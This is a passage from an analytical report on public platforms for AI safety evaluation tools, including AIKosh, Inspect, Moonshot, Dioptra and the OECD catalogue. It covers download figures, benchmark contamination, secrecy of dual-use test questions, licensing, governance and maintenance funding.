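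A call for these partners opened on 9 May 2025. IndiaAI (2025) invited universities, research institutes, companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies to submit one proposal each, and extended the deadline by a month to 9 July. Applicants had to show technical expertise in AI and have suitable facilities. The institute divides the work among partners. It considers each partner's expertise, detailed proposals and planned team, as well as its own plans, according to a notice of the call on the funding website fundsforNGOs. Testing and evaluation is one of seven areas in which partners can work.

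This arrangement lets the institute fill a particular gap, whereas a general call might bring in three deepfake detectors and no test for the problem that worries the government most. The institute can also specify how the partner should package the test. UK AISI's specification for its own tests of autonomous systems, *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues), requires every submission to use Inspect. It also requires automatic tests of any custom scorers and tools, as Abbas and colleagues note, so a buyer can check some of the work without knowing the subject.

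Judging whether the questions are good is harder. If a government asks a chemistry laboratory to write a test because its own staff lack the knowledge, those staff cannot properly judge the test they receive. The laboratory may also be the only one able to correct the questions later. If it then raises its price or loses the people who wrote them, the government can still run the test but cannot fix it. To reduce these risks, the contract could require the laboratory to hand over all the data, marking instructions and hand-marked answers, and a second team could try to reproduce the scores before the government pays in full.

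### Comparing the mistakes

Wrongly rejecting a tool does the most harm in a funding competition. A good project that the OECD's search misses is still available on GitHub, but if India's committee turns down a good proposal, the tool may never be built and outsiders cannot see what was lost. If IndiaAI published a shortlist with the applicants' permission, other funders could support some of the proposals it rejected.

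Wrongly accepting a tool does more harm in a code collection than in a catalogue, because people run the test and quote its scores. When developers each wrote their own version of a benchmark, they duplicated work, but they were likely to make different mistakes, and a disagreement between their results could expose one. If everyone uses a single shared version, a mistake in it gives them all the same wrong number. A bad catalogue entry probably misleads fewer people, though some will take a listing on an OECD website as a recommendation despite the disclaimer.

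Known institutions have an advantage outside India's calls too. Inspect Evals used to prefer tests from major companies and established groups, and a famous laboratory's code will collect stars faster than an unknown developer's. Being selected once also improves a tool's chances of being selected again, since a government grant adds to the team's track record and a published benchmark attracts users. The automated checks on the new Inspect Evals register give no credit for reputation, but they don't establish that a test is sound.

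A platform can use different methods at different stages. India's committee has to choose projects before the tools exist, so some reliance on reputation is hard to avoid. It could still hide applicants' names in a first round that considers only the idea. When a project ends, reviewers could run the finished tool on known models and read the logs, as Inspect Evals used to do with its submissions. Doing this for 13 projects would be much less work than reading 2,400 proposals.

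## How a portal lists tools, and how much they are used

India's government plans to use AIKosh, its portal for AI datasets, models and software, to share the tools it funds. The portal opened on 6 March 2025, according to a ministry answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. Safety tools make up a small part of it. Most of its holdings are datasets on subjects such as farming and health care. A separate "Toolkits" section lists software and has a category called "AI Guardrails".

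| Date | Datasets | Models | Registered users | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (launch) | over 300 | over 80 | – | – |
| July 2025 | over 3,000 | 243 | 6,000 | 13,000 |
| December 2025 | 5,500 | 251 | 11,000 | 26,000 |
| February 2026 | 7,541 | 273 | – | – |
| 2 August 2026 | 13,970 | 329 | 26,951 | 55,706 |

The February 2026 figures come from the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), and the July 2025 figures come from an earlier Bureau paper. The other rows come from Sachdeva's *Accessing AI Data*, an article for the Indian research institute IMPRI.

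Between December and August the number of datasets grew 2.5 times and downloads 2.1 times. By August there were about four downloads per dataset or model, and two per registered user. Sachdeva points out that the ministry never set a target, so it is hard to tell whether these figures are good.

### From upload to download

Suppose a university team wants to share a small model it has trained to detect threatening messages in Hindi. AIKosh accepts uploads only from members of registered organisations, so the university must register first, and a freelancer with an equally good model could not contribute it. To register, the university supplies an official email address, a colleague's contact details and a document such as a tax certificate, which AIKosh staff check.

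AIKosh's *User Manual* then sets out these steps:

1. A team member uploads the model file, or imports the model from a site such as GitHub.
2. The team member writes a short description, a longer one and some search tags, and picks a licence, a model type and a sector from menus.
3. The team member decides who may download the model.
4. The university's own administrator approves the entry.
5. AIKosh's staff review it, and the model goes live.

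The menus suit general AI models better than safety tools. The manual lists more than 50 model types, including face recognition and machine translation, but none for safety filters, so the team would probably choose "Classification Model". There is also no field for error rates, so a hospital can find out how many threats the filter misses only if the team put the figure in its free-text description.

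The licence menu has 18 entries. Some, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use, while one of the Creative Commons licences rules out commercial use. The menu also offers "Other" and "NA". Copyright normally applies even when nobody has chosen a licence, so a company that finds "NA" beside a tool should ask the team for permission before using it.

AIKosh has three access levels for models. Any registered user can download an open model. A restricted model appears in searches, but a user has to request access and give a reason, and the contributor decides whether to grant it. If the contributor hasn't answered after five days, the user can appeal, and after another five days the system passes the request to AIKosh's support team. A private model is visible only to its contributor.

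Under AIKosh's *Terms of Use*, the portal may give contributors the name and email address of anyone who downloads their work. The university could use these to warn people about a fault in the filter. But some companies may not want outsiders to know what they are testing.

It is unclear how closely AIKosh's staff examine an upload. According to the portal's help page, uploads undergo "verification" by both administrators, but the terms state that AIKosh "does not actively pre-screen Content". Both statements could be true if the staff only check that the form is complete. The manual gives no criteria for the review.

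The manual explains how to upload datasets, models and "use cases" (worked examples of an AI application), but not software toolkits. Anyone can download a toolkit without an account, while datasets and models require a login through the government's single sign-on service. A toolkit's page may offer a download button, links to code on other sites, or both.

Registered users also get a Jupyter notebook, a web page where they can write Python code and see the results below it. Someone could load the Hindi filter and a dataset of messages from the portal, run the filter on the messages and look at its mistakes without installing anything. This is enough for a quick trial, but a notebook doesn't come with a scorer or a standard log. Users who want a result that others can repeat have to write the scorer and record the details of the run themselves, or use an evaluation framework such as Inspect.

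### The guardrails page in November 2026

On 17 November 2026, AIKosh's guardrails page listed 12 toolkits, with 127 downloads in total. Eight of the 12 are modules of one "Responsible AI Toolkit", marked RAIT in the table.

| Toolkit | Downloads | Views |
|---|---|---|
| RAIT: hallucination | 58 | 435 |
| RAIT: fairness and bias | 17 | 125 |
| RAIT: safety (harmful content) | 11 | 98 |
| RAIT: explainability | 10 | 86 |
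| RAIT: security | 9 | 151 |
| RAIT: data privacy | 7 | 63 |
| RAIT: red teaming | 5 | 110 |
| RAIT: moderation layer | 3 | 58 |
| Nishpaksh (fairness) | 4 | 1,100 |
| ClawGlove (limits on what AI agents can do) | 2 | 22 |
| Sirraya LSD (hallucination) | 1 | 29 |
| Green AI Optimization Toolkit | 0 | 4 |

The eight modules account for 120 of the 127 downloads. Nearly half of those 120 are for the module on hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. The Green AI toolkit reduces the energy used in training, so it isn't really a safety tool.

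Other kinds of toolkit on AIKosh are downloaded more. On the same day, a page of mostly data-cleaning tools had nine items and 300 downloads. The *Discover Toolkits* page for data annotation, the work of labelling examples for training, had six items and 239 downloads. Two tools for removing personal details from data had 78 and 70 downloads, together more than the whole guardrails page.

Part of the gap is due to age. Time stamps in the image file names suggest that several of the data tools went up in May 2025 and the eight modules in October 2025. But a program that adds subtitles in Indian languages, apparently uploaded in late April 2026, already had 105 downloads by November. A more likely reason is that people visit a data portal for data, and look for software that helps them prepare it.

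The subtitle program had 105 downloads but only 104 views, which also casts some doubt on the counts. Either some people downloaded it more than once, or people can download a toolkit without AIKosh recording a view.

### Where the Responsible AI Toolkit came from

AIKosh's page doesn't name the supplier of the eight modules. It is most likely Infosys, a large Indian IT company, which released free software called the Infosys Responsible AI Toolkit on 26 February 2025. In NDTV's *Infosys Unveils Open Source 'Responsible AI' Toolkit To Promote Ethical Use*, a senior official of the ministry that runs AIKosh praised the release and expected start-ups to benefit from it.

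The eight modules closely match the functions of Infosys's toolkit. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Infosys Responsible AI Toolkit*, covers safety, security, privacy, explainability, fairness and hallucination detection, which are the subjects of six of the modules. *Infosys-Responsible-AI-Toolkit*, a summary on the open-source project tracker SourcePulse, also mentions a moderation layer. Only the red-teaming module has no counterpart in these descriptions. This is good evidence that Infosys supplied the modules, though a statement from AIKosh or the company would settle the question.

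The modules don't match any of the 13 projects that India funded through its two calls. If they are from Infosys, nearly all the safety software downloaded from the guardrails page was already free before AIKosh offered it. The portal may still have helped people find it. It also divides the toolkit into eight parts, so someone who only wants to check for hallucinations can see which part to download.

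### What became of the 13 funded projects

In June 2025 Kavita Bhatia, the chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, promised that four responsible AI tools would appear on AIKosh between September and December. Elets eGov, a trade magazine, listed their subjects as machine learning, bias mitigation, risk evaluation and fairness assessment. "Machine learning" may be an error for machine unlearning, which was a theme of the first call for proposals. The four tools almost certainly came from the eight projects from that call, because officials were still evaluating proposals for the second.

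Nishpaksh is the only tool on the guardrails page that clearly fits the promise. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents the tool as a way to apply a fairness standard from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body. The Centre and IIIT Delhi, where the tool was developed, were the applicants selected for the first call's project on assessing fairness. IIIT Delhi's IntelliCom Lab doesn't mention funding from IndiaAI on its page about Nishpaksh, so the evidence linking the tool to that project is that the institutions and subject match. The time stamp on the tool's image suggests that it reached AIKosh on 29 January 2026, about four weeks after the promised period ended.

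Nishpaksh compares a model's results across groups, such as men and women, and produces a report that an auditor can use. It works only on models that learn from labelled examples in tables, such as one a bank might use to approve loans, so it can't test a chatbot. The lab hopes to support other kinds of data and models later.

The other seven projects from the first call seem to be behind the June 2025 timetable, though they may not have missed their own deadlines. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, still described all eight as "underway" in its issue for the second half of March 2026. The ministry chose the eight in October 2024 and offered up to two years of support, so a project that started immediately and used the full period would finish in October 2026. The government announced the second call's five winners only in October 2025.

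None of the other 12 projects appeared on AIKosh's guardrails, data-cleaning or annotation pages in November 2026, but they may be available elsewhere. A deepfake detector is a model, so its team might put it in AIKosh's model section, and any of the teams could publish on GitHub or a university website. Nishpaksh is available from both AIKosh and GitHub. The government could clarify whether the other projects are available by publishing a list of each one's status, with links to whatever has been released.

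### What the counts leave out

Nishpaksh had 1,100 views and four downloads, or one download for every 275 views, while the eight modules had about one for every nine.

One possible reason is that people get the code elsewhere. The IntelliCom Lab links to both GitHub and AIKosh, and a programmer would probably prefer GitHub, which has the source code and lets users report faults. AIKosh's counter would miss those downloads. Many visitors may also have been curious about a new government-backed tool but had no model of the kind it can test. The public figures fit either explanation. GitHub's public data would help only a little in choosing between them, because it includes a project's stars but not the number of times people have copied it with the "clone" command, which only those who run the project can see.

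The modules' 120 downloads may also represent fewer than 120 people. If nobody downloaded the same module twice, the number of people could be as low as 58, if everyone who took another module also took the one on hallucinations, or as high as 120, if everyone took just one. Repeat downloads would make the number lower. For comparison, SourcePulse lists 274 GitHub stars for the Infosys toolkit, but a star only shows that someone bookmarked it.

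It is also hard to tell from a download count how much a tool is used. AIKosh would count one download for a hospital group's IT department that downloaded a tool once and used it to check the chatbots in 40 clinics, and one for a student who downloaded the same tool, failed to install it and gave up.

Download counts can overstate how many people use Inspect and Moonshot, because both are Python packages that programs often install automatically. A team that tests its own code on a fresh machine 20 times a day could generate 600 downloads of Inspect in a month, even if only three people looked at the results. Comparing that number with AIKosh's 127 would greatly exaggerate the difference in use. Moonshot can also run inside a company's own release process, and a test of an unreleased product usually leaves no public trace.

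Named users are better evidence of use. METR, Apollo Research and the US institute, then called CAISI, adopted Inspect's sandboxes, so several organisations whose work is testing models depend on at least part of the software. This evidence is skewed toward large, well-connected users, though, because a small firm that uses Inspect every day may never mention it in public.

AIKosh already has the names and email addresses of people who download datasets and models, so it could email a sample of them six months later to ask how they used the downloads. This wouldn't work for the guardrails page, because toolkits don't require an account. Requiring a login would help AIKosh count users but would probably put some of them off, so a voluntary question at download seems better.

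The OECD relies on volunteers to describe their experience with a tool, and its entry for the Infosys toolkit has no such accounts.

### Stored copies and links

The UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques, like the OECD's catalogue, only links to tools on other sites. AIKosh stores some tools and links to others. When a contributor adds a dataset from Kaggle or a model from Hugging Face, two popular sites for sharing datasets and models, AIKosh imports the description and a link. Organisations can also keep their data on their own servers and let people find and download it through AIKosh.

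A stored copy can go out of date. Suppose the university team finds that its filter misses threats in Hindi written with Latin letters, and corrects the version on GitHub the same day. The copy on AIKosh keeps the fault until someone uploads the new version. People who download it in the meantime get a model that runs normally but still misses those threats. AIKosh keeps a history of the versions uploaded to it, but this history doesn't show whether a newer version exists elsewhere.

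A link normally leads to the current version, but it can break. If the team moves its code or the university closes the website, a catalogue's users get an error message. The more serious problem is that the tool may be gone altogether, including the exact version that others used in published tests, unless the catalogue stored a copy.

A link can also keep working after the tool it leads to has changed. A catalogue entry might describe a test with 200 questions whose author has since replaced half of them. Dates in the catalogue don't help much. The OECD added TrustLLM, a set of tests for language models, on 12 October 2026, although researchers had presented it at a conference in 2024. Someone sorting by date would find it among the newest entries.

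Catalogues grow more easily, because a new entry needs only a description and a link. In late November 2026, the first page of the OECD's catalogue had 20 entries, all uploaded between 12 October and 12 November. Thirteen were technical and seven procedural, ranging from NVIDIA's software for verifying its chips to a bias checker for beginners. AIKosh's guardrails page seems to have taken almost eleven months to reach 12 items.

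A catalogue with more links needs more checking. If 5% of links broke each year and nobody repaired them, about 14% would be broken after three years. The OECD's rule of removing entries that nobody has updated for two years limits the build-up of broken links, but a link can break the day after its last check. AIKosh has a similar problem on a small scale, because the pictures for some of its data-cleaning tools load from what appears to be a staging server, where developers test changes. The pictures will disappear if someone switches that server off.

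A platform can avoid most of these problems by storing a copy and also linking to the original. Each entry would show the version number and date of the copy, and a program could check weekly whether the link still works and whether the author has released a newer version. The platform could then warn users and keep the old copy, which researchers may need to repeat an earlier result. Storage would be cheap for software such as Nishpaksh but much more expensive for large models.

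## What is published and what is held back

Anyone can download the tests in Inspect Evals, along with the right answers. Governments keep other tests partly or wholly private to prevent contamination, the leak of questions into training data, and because some tests contain material that would help someone do harm.

### Why testers withhold questions

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways test questions can leak into training data. Programs that copy the web may collect the test files from a public code repository, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Datasets for later stages of training can include similar questions with answers, and some developers add test questions on purpose to get a higher score. Filters that remove exact copies don't catch paraphrases.

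Test logs can also make questions and answers public, because the Inspect logs a team publishes to let others check a result contain both.

The effect on a score is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share c of the questions has leaked and that the model gets all of those right. If its true accuracy is a, the reported score is

c + (1 − c)a

With a = 0.60 and c = 0.30, this gives 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72. The gain is c(1 − a), so weaker models gain more. A model with a true accuracy of 0.90 would rise only to 0.93.

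In a refusal test, contamination makes a model look safer than it is. If a model refused 60% of harmful requests in general, and its developer had trained it to refuse 30% of the requests in the test, it would score 72%. Users would get harmful answers to 40 of every 100 harmful requests, not the 28 that the score would suggest. In a test of dangerous knowledge, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that has memorised the answers seems to know more than it does.

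The second reason for secrecy applies mainly to chemical, biological and cyber attacks. To find out whether a model could help with one, a tester needs questions about the difficult steps and a marking guide. The marking guide is more dangerous because it contains the right answers, but an attacker could also learn from the questions which steps experts consider the main obstacles.

Hazard and contamination call for different kinds of secrecy. Showing hazardous questions to a developer's safety staff might do little harm, but a tester worried about contamination has to keep questions away from developers above all. The tester can publish a question after retiring it if contamination is the only worry, while a hazardous question may have to stay private permanently.

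### How much contamination distorts scores

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares models' results on published questions with their results on paraphrases of the same questions. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. The paper uses existing results for 47 public models on 3,691 questions from four benchmarks of science, mathematics, everyday reasoning and general knowledge.

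They tested the method on small Llama 2 models with known amounts of contamination. Training on the test questions produced an average gap of 18.7 percentage points between originals and paraphrases, after correcting for differences in difficulty. A single pass produced a gap of 6.2 points. Two models trained only on legitimate material showed no real gap. Under the formula above, a model that had seen the whole test would get full marks, so the formula describes the worst case. Real models memorise some questions imperfectly, and what they learn may also help with the paraphrases.

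Scoring the 47 public models on paraphrases hardly changed their ranking. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed clear signs that the model had gained more than the others. Xiao and Cheng also added a heavily contaminated model to the mathematics ranking, and it fell 17 places when scored on paraphrases, which shows that the method can detect larger distortions.

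This helps people find out which model is better at mathematics, but it is less useful for safety, where a model's absolute performance matters more than its rank. A hospital needs to know how often a chatbot gives harmful advice, and it can't work that out from a rank of fifth out of 47.

The study also doesn't show how much contamination has raised the public models' own scores, because its method can't detect a gain that all of them share. Those models, which include Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, date from 2024 or earlier, and Xiao and Cheng warn that the method may miss contamination in newer reasoning models. It also missed models trained on the paraphrases, although a comparison with newly written questions detected them. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 study that used newly written school mathematics questions and found that some models were up to 8% less accurate on them.

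### Five degrees of openness

A public body can publish a test in full, keep it entirely private, or do something in between.

| What the body offers | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Framework only | Write and run their own tests |
| Framework with sample questions | See how the questions and marking work, but not reproduce official scores |
| Full public test | Run, check and correct the test, or train a model on it |
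| Private test run on request | Submit a model and compare its score with others |
| Results only | Read the scores of models the tester chose |

NIST's Dioptra is almost entirely a framework, because users supply the model, the data and most of the steps. Inspect began as a framework with a few examples, and its companion collection now offers complete public tests.

WMDP is a public test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its questions can be public because they cover expert knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help an attacker. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models scored 78–86% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and 65–77% on its 408 chemistry questions. The questions have been public since 2024, so models may have memorized the answers, and these totals alone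 can't show whether they did.

In July 2026, NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a private test that it runs on request. In its road map, NIST (2026) invites developers to submit models and owners of unpublished datasets to submit a dataset and a task. NIST keeps the data in a closed environment, runs the models there and publishes their scores, with measures of uncertainty, on a leaderboard. Anyone who accepts the rules can ask to take part.

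AITE launched with three tests and results for one model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests but has set no dates. The first tasks, according to NIST, are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so AITE doesn't yet test for harmful behaviour. The same arrangement could work for a safety test if developers were willing to hand over their models.

Many companies keep their models' weights secret and might refuse to give them to an outside tester. If the tester instead sends its questions to the company's computers, the company could record them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a trial of software meant to avoid both problems. In the trial, Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The institute used its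 own unreleased questions, and AVERI used a private set from MLCommons, an industry consortium.

The trial worked as follows:

1. Each side submitted its confidential files and code.
2. The parties approved what would run.
3. The test ran inside an enclave, a protected area of a computer that its operator should not be able to read.

The testers never saw the model's weights, and Google never saw the questions or the model's replies. OpenMined, which makes the software, calls this the first test of its kind on a leading company's private model. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud service, so the testers still had to trust the hardware to keep their questions from Google. CAISI has since begun to study such methods under an agreement announced in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

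Some of UK AISI's own tests are at the closed end of the scale. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested 16 models in its first year. It wrote in late 2024 that it could not release all its results because they "often contain sensitive material". For some tests, outsiders get neither the questions nor the scores. The institute also released dozens of other evaluations for Inspect, so its work covers most of the scale.

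Some of the institute's tests would be hard to share even without secrecy. In its human uplift studies, people such as novices or computer science students attempt potentially harmful tasks with an AI system, and the institute measures whether the system helps them. Another country could copy the instructions, but it would have to recruit its own participants.

### DualChem

Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI, announced DualChem on 28 October 2026. It is the first benchmark from the company's February 2025 research agreement with CAISSI. Sehwag (2026) says in *Introducing DualChem* that CAISSI and other US government experts informed DualChem's scope and question categories. FedScoop reports in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the government also chose chemistry as the subject.

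Experts curated DualChem's 600 chemistry questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. The questions are realistic, such as how to carry out a general laboratory process, and their answers could serve either a good or a bad purpose. Earlier tests focused on openly harmful requests.

Scale ran about 30 leading models on the questions. The models averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the 95% confidence interval around that top score is roughly plus or minus four percentage points.

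Accuracy is hard to interpret as a safety score, because better chemistry answers help both honest chemists and attackers. The findings on judgement are more worrying, because models often recognised that a question had a possible harmful use and answered it anyway. The researchers expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale has released its DualChem findings in a research paper, but the questions appear to be private. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that "the data is held out" so that models would not have seen it. He did not say whether this covers all 600 questions. FedScoop's report mentions no practice set, scoring code or way for outsiders to have a model tested. On this evidence, DualChem belongs in the "results only" row, although the government presumably has fuller access.

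Keeping the questions private may also protect them less than it seems to. If Scale ran the models through their makers' ordinary online services, those companies received all the questions, and Scale depends on them not to train on the questions.

### The case against secrecy

Outsiders can't find the mistakes in a private test. If the marking guide were wrong for 30 of DualChem's 600 questions, a perfect model would score 95%, and outsiders wouldn't know why. Public tests contain mistakes too, but anyone who reads the code or the answers can report them. Fenkell argues that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. The formula for contamination supports his argument, but Scale builds such tests, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

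Keeping a benchmark's questions secret also limits who benefits from it. A small country's health ministry can download WMDP and run it on a model that a local company has trained. With DualChem, which is secret, the ministry can read the scores of about 30 models that Scale chose, but it can't add a model or translate the questions.

Some chemistry tests could avoid hazardous content. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, from the newsletter osint4cbrne, proposes an open benchmark in which models look for signs of weapons activity in realistic material, such as an odd customs record or a photograph of a factory. The benchmark would draw its correct answers from cases that are already public and include harmless cases to measure false alarms. It would be useful to investigators, but it would not measure whether a model helps attackers, and its questions could still leak into training data. NIST treats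 the effect of publishing benchmarks on later testing as an open research question.

One partial remedy is a public practice set. The tester writes a pool of questions, splits it at random and publishes one half. Outsiders can see what the questions are like and try their software on them, while official scores come from the private half.

A large gap between a model's two scores would also suggest contamination. With 300 questions in each half, scores of 0.72 on the public half and 0.60 on the private half would differ by about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. A gap of 0.05 would be too small to rule out chance.

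Testers can also replace their questions regularly. Scale AI's *SciPredict* asks models to predict the results of experiments, all taken from papers that first appeared online after 31 March 2025. This protection weakens as developers train models on newer material. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* draws MedChemBench, a set of 99 drug-chemistry problems, from 117 papers and patents. OpenAI can't rule out that its models had already seen those sources, according to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026).

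Old questions are often worth replacing. Ellison, Lee and colleagues found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026) that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that much of the useful information in an old benchmark comes from the few questions that are still hard and have not leaked.

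Replacing test questions between editions makes it harder to track progress. If a model scores 0.70 on one edition and 0.62 on the next, the new questions may be harder, or some of the old ones may have leaked. Testers can reduce this problem by using some of the same private questions in both editions.

Giving vetted researchers access is probably the best remedy when tests are too hazardous to publish. They could check the questions on the tester's premises, or send in code to run there. But each additional researcher adds some risk of a leak. If each of 50 researchers independently had a 1% chance of leaking the questions, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. And if a government admitted only its own citizens, researchers from smaller countries would be no better off.

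### What licences allow

People who want to reuse a public test still need permission from whoever owns the rights. A packaged test may have separate licences for its code, its questions and the weights of any model that comes with it, such as a grader.

Licences for code are the most settled. Apache 2.0 is about as permissive as the MIT licence that Inspect uses, and it also grants users rights to the contributors' relevant patents. Under the GNU General Public License, anyone who distributes a changed version has to offer its source code on the same terms. A company that only uses its changed version internally doesn't have to publish the source code.

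Questions and other data often have Creative Commons licences. The most permissive common one, CC BY, mainly requires users to give credit. A non-commercial licence can leave a company unsure whether it may run the test on a product it plans to sell. A no-derivatives licence prevents people from sharing altered versions, so a researcher could not publish a Hindi translation or a set of paraphrases like those Xiao and Cheng used. None of these licences helps if the author copied questions from an exam that belongs to someone else.

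Licensing is least settled for model weights. In many countries it is unclear whether copyright protects them, and some developers write their own terms. Meta's licences for its Llama models, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and they prohibit a list of harmful uses. A red team that wants a model to write attack prompts should check whether the licence exempts safety testing. Permission to use the weights doesn't usually include access to the training data, so a hospital may be allowed to change a safety filter but unable to see the examples used to train it.

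A licence can also forbid training on the questions, but this won't stop programs that copy web pages automatically. Some authors therefore add a canary, a unique string of characters, to their files. If a model later reproduces the string, its developer almost certainly trained it on a copy of the file. A model that doesn't reproduce the string may still have been trained on the questions, since someone may have copied them without it.

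A public platform might list a test with MIT-licensed code, questions licensed only for non-commercial use, and a grader whose licence rules out a company's intended use. The company could use the code freely, but it might need permission for the questions and would have to find another grader.

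## Who runs a platform, pays for it and keeps it in repair

A licence lets people reuse a test but doesn't oblige anyone to repair it when it breaks. Whether anyone repairs it depends on who controls the platform, how much money they have and whether the people who understand the code still work on it.

### Five forms of control

The five platforms in the table belong to five different kinds of body.

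| Platform | Who decides | Who pays | Who may change the code | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIKosh (a ministry's division) | IndiaAI, under the ministry | Indian government | IndiaAI for the portal, contributors for their own tools | Contributors and users |
| Inspect (a state research institute) | UK AISI, inside a government department | UK government, with outside help | Anyone may propose a change, and the maintainers accept or reject it | Users, since the MIT licence gives no warranty |
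| Moonshot (a foundation with company members) | The foundation and its owner, IMDA, with guidance from members | Mainly IMDA, it seems | Anyone who follows the foundation's contribution process | Users, since the Apache licence gives no warranty |
| Dioptra (a standards agency) | NIST, under the Department of Commerce | US government | Anyone may propose a change, and NIST accepts or rejects it | Users, since NIST offers its software "as is" |
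| OECD catalogue (an international secretariat) | The secretariat, for member countries | Mainly member countries | Each tool's author | Whoever submitted the entry |

IndiaAI is the closest to its ministry. According to AIKosh's *Privacy Policy*, the ministry set up IndiaAI as an "independent business division" under the Digital India Corporation. That independence looks limited, because IndiaAI's chief executive was also an additional secretary in the ministry in January 2025, as IndiaAI's announcement of the safety institute shows.

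Under AIKosh's terms of use, IndiaAI can remove a tool without notice, and it can change or close the whole service without liability. The government owns the portal's code and outsiders may not copy or alter it, so nobody else could legally use it to reopen AIKosh if IndiaAI closed the service. Contributors would still own their tools and could publish them elsewhere. When a contributor's account ends, IndiaAI tries to delete that contributor's uploads within 90 days, including public ones, so a test that other people rely on could disappear if a university closed its account.

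Outsiders have far more influence over Inspect, because anyone can read the code, copy it and propose a change. More than 240 people have contributed to the main program, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. One contributor, writing in Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, reports 56 accepted changes, including 28 to the main program. The work took seven months instead of the planned two.

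Inspect Evals, the companion collection of tests, now accepts code only from people its maintainers have already approved, according to the UK AI Security Institute's package page of November 2026. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload the log of a run that shows it. The maintainers then read the log to judge how serious the fault is and what caused it.

It is less clear who controls Moonshot. The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit company wholly owned by IMDA, according to the foundation's *About the Foundation*, but it also has company members. In July, the law firm Rajah & Tann's *Singapore Launches the AI Verify Foundation* (2023) listed seven premier members: Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce, Aicadium and IMDA. The firm wrote that these seven would set the strategic direction and the development plan. More than 60 general members had no such role.

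The AI Verify Foundation's *Membership Charter* gives each premier member's representative one vote on a governing committee. Two-thirds of the representatives make a quorum, and a majority then decides. With seven members, five would be a quorum and three votes could be enough to decide. Companies that sell AI systems could therefore outvote IMDA on developing tools to test such systems.

They have less power than the voting rules suggest. The committee's job is mostly to give "guidance", and under a footnote to the charter, members don't have the legal rights of a company's members. IMDA, as the owner, could presumably overrule them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it ever has, because the committee's meetings are confidential unless it decides otherwise.

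The charter requires contributors to offer their code under the Apache 2.0 licence and sign a statement about its origin. The foundation publishes all its code under the same licence. The charter also provides for a technical committee, which the governing committee will form "at an appropriate time". The charter sets no deadline for fixing faults.

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, controls Dioptra, but companies can do much of the work on other tests. Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the findings from the chemistry benchmark DualChem and make the policy decisions, and that Scale could easily build more such tests in other fields. The government would then have more tests, but it might depend on Scale to repair them.

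The OECD's secretariat controls a tool's catalogue entry but not the tool itself. If a fairness test has a bug, the secretariat can correct or delete the entry, but only the test's author can fix the bug.

### How much of the money goes to shared tools

In May 2026 The Indian Express reported that UK AISI had £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, and that the US centre, then called CAISI, would receive about $10 million in 2026.

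These figures differ by a factor of 48, but they probably cover different periods. The UK AI Security Institute's *About* gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, and at that rate £360 million would last about five and a half years. At the newspaper's exchange rate, £66 million is $88 million, so the yearly gap is roughly nine to one, which is still large for two institutes with similar jobs.

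Neither sum is a budget for shared tools. UK AISI's money also pays for testing companies' models before release, its own research and grants to other researchers. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, but it does not appear to publish how much of their time goes into Inspect. The US figure covers all the centre's work, and other parts of NIST may fund Dioptra.

The best public evidence of upkeep costs comes from Inspect Evals. Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, began managing the collection under contract for UK AISI in January 2025. In a request to donors that autumn, it valued its work so far at about £110,000 and expected £53,000 from the institute for September to November. At that rate, a year of maintenance would cost about £212,000, or 0.3% of £66 million. The share spent on shared tools is higher, because this figure excludes the institute's own engineers who work on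 Inspect and its sandboxes.

Arcadia had asked the institute to raise its staffing from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time posts to three, but got only 1.2 because of budget limits and a new requirement to pay value-added tax out of the contract. The maintainers aimed to answer every bug report and code submission within three days. They estimated that meeting this target 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineers' time, apparently per week, and they expected to have fewer than 45. They warned that unfixed bugs would probably pile up as a result.

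Private donors filled the gap with $50,000, which raised the three-month budget from £53,000 to about £90,000. Donations therefore paid for roughly 40% of the upkeep of a collection that both the British and American governments were using. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda both contributed, and both thought that a larger funder should take over. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the foundation Open Philanthropy had already paid to coordinate volunteers, while UK AISI paid for development and maintenance.

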